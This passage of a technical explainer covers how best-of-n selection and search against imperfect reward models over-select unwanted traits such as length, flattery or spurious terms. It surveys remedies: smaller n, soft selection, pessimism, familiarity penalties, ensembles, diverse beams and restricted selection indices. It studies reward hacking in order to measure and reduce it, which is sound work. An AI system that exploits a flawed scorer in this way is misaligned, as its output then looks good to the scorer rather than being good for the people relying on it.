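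In seven runs, the search found an exact equation, but this rule selected a different one. Five of these were AgenticEvolve runs in which the exact equation was also the smallest. On one chemistry problem, the exact equation had 10 symbols and an error of 2.126 × 10⁻¹⁵. The rule selected one with 16 symbols and an error of 2.123 × 10⁻¹⁵. The difference in error was due to numerical rounding. The rule was meant to balance accuracy against simplicity, but it had selected for unnecessary terms. The practical harm was small, because each extra term changed the output by less than a thousandth of the target's standard deviation.

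The other two runs came from competing systems. In both, the rule discarded the smallest exact equation because its error was too high. In one, a system called SR-Scientist was modelling population growth, and the chosen equation contained an extra sine term that corrected for rounding in the stored time values. This equation had a lower error than the exact law, even on test data outside the training range, although the sine term had nothing to do with the population.

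## How can unwanted selection be measured and reduced?

A developer can estimate how best-of-n shifts any trait from one pool of base-model answers.

1. For each of many prompts, draw m answers from the base model, with m at least as large as the largest n of interest.
2. Score every answer and measure its traits.
3. Rank the answers to each prompt by score and calculate each one's probability of winning at each n.
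4. Weight each trait by these probabilities to get its mean among winners, then average over prompts.
5. Do the same with trusted labels for quality, and find the n at which average quality stops rising.

The ranking formula in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the probabilities in step 3, but for large pools it divides one enormous number by another. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this by cancelling common factors. An equivalent shortcut is to give the top answer a probability of n/m and multiply by (k − n)/(k − 1) to get from rank k to the rank below. If several answers have the same score, the group's probability of winning is

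(C(E, n) − C(L, n)) / C(m, n)

where E answers score at or below that level and L score below it. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use this count for repeated answers.

The estimates become less precise as n grows, because a few top answers carry most of the weight. When m is much larger than n, an estimate is about as precise as one from 2m/n equally weighted answers. Suppose the lengths of answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 150 tokens. With 256 answers per prompt, the estimated mean length at n = 16 has a standard error of about 27 tokens for one prompt and 2 tokens over 200 prompts. At n = 256, the estimate depends on a single answer per prompt, and its standard error over 200 prompts is about 11 tokens. Real differences between prompts add to these errors.

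You can also learn little from a pool about faults too rare to appear in it, so Gui, Shao and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the pool.

### Trusted labels for quality

A program can measure length or count lists, but measuring quality requires labels from people, tests or a better scorer, and these must not come from the scores used to pick the winner. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies judges whose scores for the same answer vary from one reading to the next. The highest-scoring answer probably scored too high by chance, so that score overstates its quality. Developers can avoid this bias by taking several independent readings of each answer, selecting with some and evaluating with the rest. This corrects for random variation, but not for a judge that consistently overrates an answer.

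Labelling a whole pool is expensive. Schweisthal and colleagues need only one trusted label per prompt, on an answer drawn at random from the base model. A cheap model estimates the quality of all the answers, and the label corrects it:

estimate = (average cheap estimate among winners) + w × (label − cheap estimate for the labelled answer)

Here w is the labelled answer's relative fitness at the chosen n. The average of w times the cheap model's error over base-model answers equals the model's average error among winners. The correction therefore removes the bias even if the cheap model is poor, but it increases random error because w can be as high as n. If the cheap estimates are typically off by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and these errors are unrelated to w, the correction has a standard error of about 0.04 at n = 16 and 0.09 at n = 100, even with 1,000 prompts.

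Choosing the n with the highest estimate therefore risks choosing one whose estimate is high by chance. The safer of Schweisthal and colleagues' two rules calculates lower confidence limits on the improvement over a single answer, for all candidate values of n together. It picks the n with the highest limit, or n = 1 if no limit is above zero. They report accurate estimates and effective choices of n on GSM8K with several base models and reward models.

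Gui, Shao and colleagues tested a simpler check on the 32-answer pools in Preference Proxy Evaluations. They used half of the questions to see whether the top four answers were correct less often than average. If they were, the researchers limited n and tested the limit on the other half. The check predicted where a limit would help about as well as the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy did, but it also suggests a value for n.

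### Selecting less strongly

The simplest remedy is a smaller n. If traits and scores are jointly normal, going from best-of-16 to best-of-4 reduces every shift by 42 per cent, so the gain in quality shrinks by the same proportion as the unwanted shifts. A smaller n helps most when the scorer's worst errors are among its highest scores.

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates but chooses among them at random:

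chance of returning candidate i = e^(λrᵢ) / (sum of e^(λrⱼ) over all n candidates)

At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which needs only one setting. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. The relative fitness of an answer at percentile u is then

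(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1))

Best-of-Poisson is very close to the optimal exponential tilt by percentile. At the same average percentile, their divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. But the fitness of the best-scoring answer is μ + 1, which is also the average number of candidates. Best-of-Poisson therefore protects no better against a flaw at the very top of the score range than best-of-n does with the same average number of candidates.

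Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm chooses the setting for any of these methods. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the setting at which average true reward stops changing. For best-of-n, this is where true reward has zero covariance with ln u among the winners, where u is the proxy percentile. Khalaf and colleagues' turning-point theorem doesn't hold as generally as stated, so such a point can also be a minimum, and there can be more than one. Calculating average true reward across the whole range of settings from the same sample avoids this problem. Schweisthal and colleagues note that HedgeTune also needs a true reward for every sampled answer and doesn't measure its own uncertainty.

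Khalaf and colleagues constructed an example in which the scorer was wrong about the top 5 per cent of answers. Once n reached about 50, tuned soft best-of-n had a true reward about 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-n. With trained reward models, tuning either method reached the peak of the true reward. When a reward model was harmful at every n, the best setting was no selection.

These comparisons favour soft selection because they hold n fixed at a large value. In the earlier example of poor answers in the top 5 per cent, best-of-5 raises average quality to 0.66. Soft selection by percentile from a very large pool reaches 0.63 with the best λ, because it gives more weight to mediocre answers, and it requires many more candidates. In this case, a developer who can choose n freely would do better to reduce it.

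Aminian and colleagues compared best-of-n with soft selection on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using a language model to judge harmlessness. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n and soft selection reduced the damage, but all the average scores were between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. With a strong reward model, ordinary best-of-n did well and needed no softening. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports tests of four strengths of soft selection at n = 75. No single strength was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every kind of verifier error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

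### Caution about unfamiliar answers

A reward model is more likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. Huang and colleagues limit the damage with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for a distribution in which relative fitness rises in a straight line with the score above a cutoff c:

w = (r − c) / β if r is above c, and 0 otherwise

The algorithm sets the cutoff c so that fitness averages one. It then considers the candidates one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its fitness, and returns the first it accepts. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8 and the best answer has a fitness of 10. This maximum stays at 10 whether the developer draws 100 candidates or 10,000, whereas under best-of-n it equals n.

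To reach the lowest regret that any method can guarantee, the algorithm needs the right β, which requires knowing the reward model's error and how well the base model covers good answers. The guarantee also requires more candidates. Ignoring coverage, constants and logarithms, a root-mean-square error of 0.001 requires on the order of 1,000 candidates, compared with 100 for the weaker guarantee of best-of-n.

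In Huang and colleagues' tests with the small model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, best-of-8,192 with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to the base model, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy by 12 to 13 per cent, and the pessimistic algorithm did about the same. The comparison uses the best β for the pessimistic algorithm but doesn't tune n for best-of-n, so it shows that the pessimistic algorithm protects against too large an n, but not that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

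*From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. Its authors train a small network on ordinary base-model answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The prediction error tends to be larger for unusual answers, so it serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

Training this network requires no quality labels, but choosing λ requires them. Scoring an answer takes roughly twice as much compute as using the reward model alone. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers at n = 512, with the network trained only on GSM8K.

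| Benchmark | Reward alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, but selecting by familiarity alone did almost as well there and better on the other two benchmarks. Much of the improvement may therefore come from relying less on a poor reward model.

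The penalty itself selects for familiar answers. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 solutions was long, wrong and ignored the required answer format. The penalty moved it to 996th and raised a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first. On these benchmarks, an answer in the usual format is also easier to grade as correct. On a task that calls for an unusual idea, the same penalty could remove the best answer. A more accurate predictor network worked slightly worse because it could also reproduce the representations of unusual answers.

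### Several scorers

Using several reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them. Taking the lowest of five scores, as Coste and colleagues did, can prevent a decline in quality that averaging doesn't, but it requires training five reward models and running all of them on every candidate.

In the earlier example, where reward models share a bonus for an unwanted trait, averaging more models' scores raises the correlation with quality from 0.67 for one model to 0.83 for five and 0.89 for an unlimited number. The first few extra models therefore bring most of the benefit. Averaging also raises the correlation with the unwanted trait, to at most 0.45.

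Taking the lowest score from several reward models doesn't correct errors they all share. If every model gives an extra point for flattery, the lowest score for a flattering answer is also a point higher. Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share, so agreement among five similar models is weak evidence that the answer they score highest is good. Finding shared errors requires labels from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes.

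### Keeping different prefixes

To stop versions of one overrated idea from filling the beam, Joo and Klabjan's maximin search keeps the set of m prefixes with the highest value of

(sum of their PRM scores) − B × √(sum of Kᵢⱼ over all i and j in the set)

Kᵢⱼ measures how similar prefixes i and j are in the PRM's internal representation, from 1 if they are identical towards 0 if they are very different. The square root is m if all the prefixes are identical and √m if no two are similar. Joo and Klabjan prove that if similar prefixes have similar errors and B limits the size of those errors, the whole penalty is the largest possible error in the total score. Maximin search therefore chooses the set with the highest guaranteed total score.

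Suppose two prefixes are near copies of each other, with scores of 0.80 and 0.79, and a different prefix scores 0.70. With B = 0.2, keeping the two near copies gives 1.59 − 0.40 = 1.19. Keeping the 0.80 prefix and the different one gives 1.50 − 0.28 = 1.22, so the search keeps that pair, whereas ordinary beam search would have kept the near copies.

Finding the best set exactly is hard, so the program builds one greedily and then swaps prefixes in and out as long as the swaps improve it. With 16 candidates, this added 0.27 per cent to the running time. The method needs no further training. Joo and Klabjan set B based on how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution.

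Across two small models, four mathematics benchmarks and budgets of 16 and 64, maximin search had the highest accuracy in 10 of the 16 settings and tied for the highest in 4. The paper reports average relative gains over ordinary PRM-guided beam search of 17 to 35 per cent, but the accuracies it lists give averages of 3 to 28 per cent. The largest gains come from AIME 2024, where a rise from 8.9 to 16.7 per cent is about two more problems out of 30. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the differences ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4. Since maximin search needs so little extra computation, even gains of this size would be worth having.

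Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 problems. At a standard deviation of 1, ordinary beam search lost 12.7 per cent of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4 per cent, or about one problem. But the noise was independent between prefixes, so the test doesn't show how well maximin search handles the shared errors it was designed for. They also didn't measure traits such as length. If a PRM rewards a mannerism that occurs in otherwise different solutions, the prefixes in a varied beam can still all share it.

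### Removing a trait from the score

Animal breeders sometimes want to improve one trait while holding another constant. In 1959, Kempthorne and Nordskog proposed a restricted selection index for this purpose, a score adjusted so that selection on it leaves the chosen trait unchanged on average. Applied to length, the idea is to subtract a multiple of length from the reward:

s′ = s − b × (z − z̄)

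Here s is the original score, z the answer's length and z̄ the average length for that prompt. The covariance of the new score with length is Cov(s, z) − b × Var(z), which is zero when

b = Cov(s, z) / Var(z)

Selection for length can be reduced by subtracting b(length − average length) from each answer's score, where b is the slope of a line fitted to score against length. Estimating b requires only scores and lengths from the pool, not quality labels. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, lengths have a standard deviation of 150 tokens, and their correlation is 0.3, then b is 0.002 per token, and an answer 100 tokens longer than average loses 0.2 points. If score and length are jointly normal, the adjusted score is independent of length, so best-of-16 no longer selects answers that are on average 80 tokens longer than the pool average.

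Whether quality benefits depends on how closely length is associated with it. If all three are jointly normal, the adjusted score's correlation with quality is

(ρ_sv − ρ_sz × ρ_zv) / √(1 − ρ_sz²)

where v is quality and each ρ is the correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. The table gives the gain in quality at n = 16, in standard deviations, when the original score has a correlation of 0.6 with quality and 0.3 with length.

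| Correlation of length with quality | Gain, original score | Gain, adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.83 |

If length is unrelated to quality, removing its effect from the score reduces noise. But if longer answers are often better because they contain more information, the adjustment also removes some of the score's information about quality. In this example, the adjustment lowers the gain once length's correlation with quality exceeds about 0.09. A developer who cares only about quality should instead fit quality to score and length together, which requires trusted labels. The best combination penalizes length only when its correlation with quality is below 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, and rewards it above that.

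The restriction can also fail to hold length constant, because best-of-n uses ranks rather than scores. In the earlier example with checks, a scorer gave one point for a check, and most answers with a check were long. The formula gives b = 0.6, so the adjusted scores are 1 for a short answer with a check, 0.4 for a long one with a check, 0 for a short one without and −0.6 for a long one without. These scores have zero covariance with length. But they produce the same ranking as when ties went to the shorter answer, so best-of-2 still raises the share of long answers from 50 to 57 per cent. Under the Price equation, holding average length constant requires relative fitness, rather than the score, to have zero covariance with length.

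For a given n, a developer can use the pool to search for the value of b that leaves mean length among winners unchanged. Such a value may not exist when there are only a few distinct scores. In this example, the share of long answers jumps from 57 to 41 per cent when b reaches 1, without passing through 50.

The right b also changes with n. Suppose adjusted scores are evenly spread and both the worst and the best answers are long, with an average length of 300 + 600 × (u − 0.5)² tokens at percentile u. The base model's average length is then 350 tokens. Across all answers, length and percentile have zero covariance, so best-of-2 leaves the average at 350. Best-of-16 raises it to 419 because most of its winners come from high percentiles, where length rises with the score.

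A developer can't simply apply an adjustment measured on complete base-model answers to beam search, because later candidates extend prefixes that earlier rounds selected. A new prompt style or further training can also change the association between length and score, in which case the developer has to draw a new pool.

Restricting one trait leaves the scorer's other biases in place. If the use of lists correlates at 0.3 with the original score and not at all with length, its correlation with the length-adjusted score rises to 0.31. A developer can restrict several traits together by fitting the score to all of them and subtracting the fitted part, but if a trait is a sign of real quality, restricting it removes some of that quality too.
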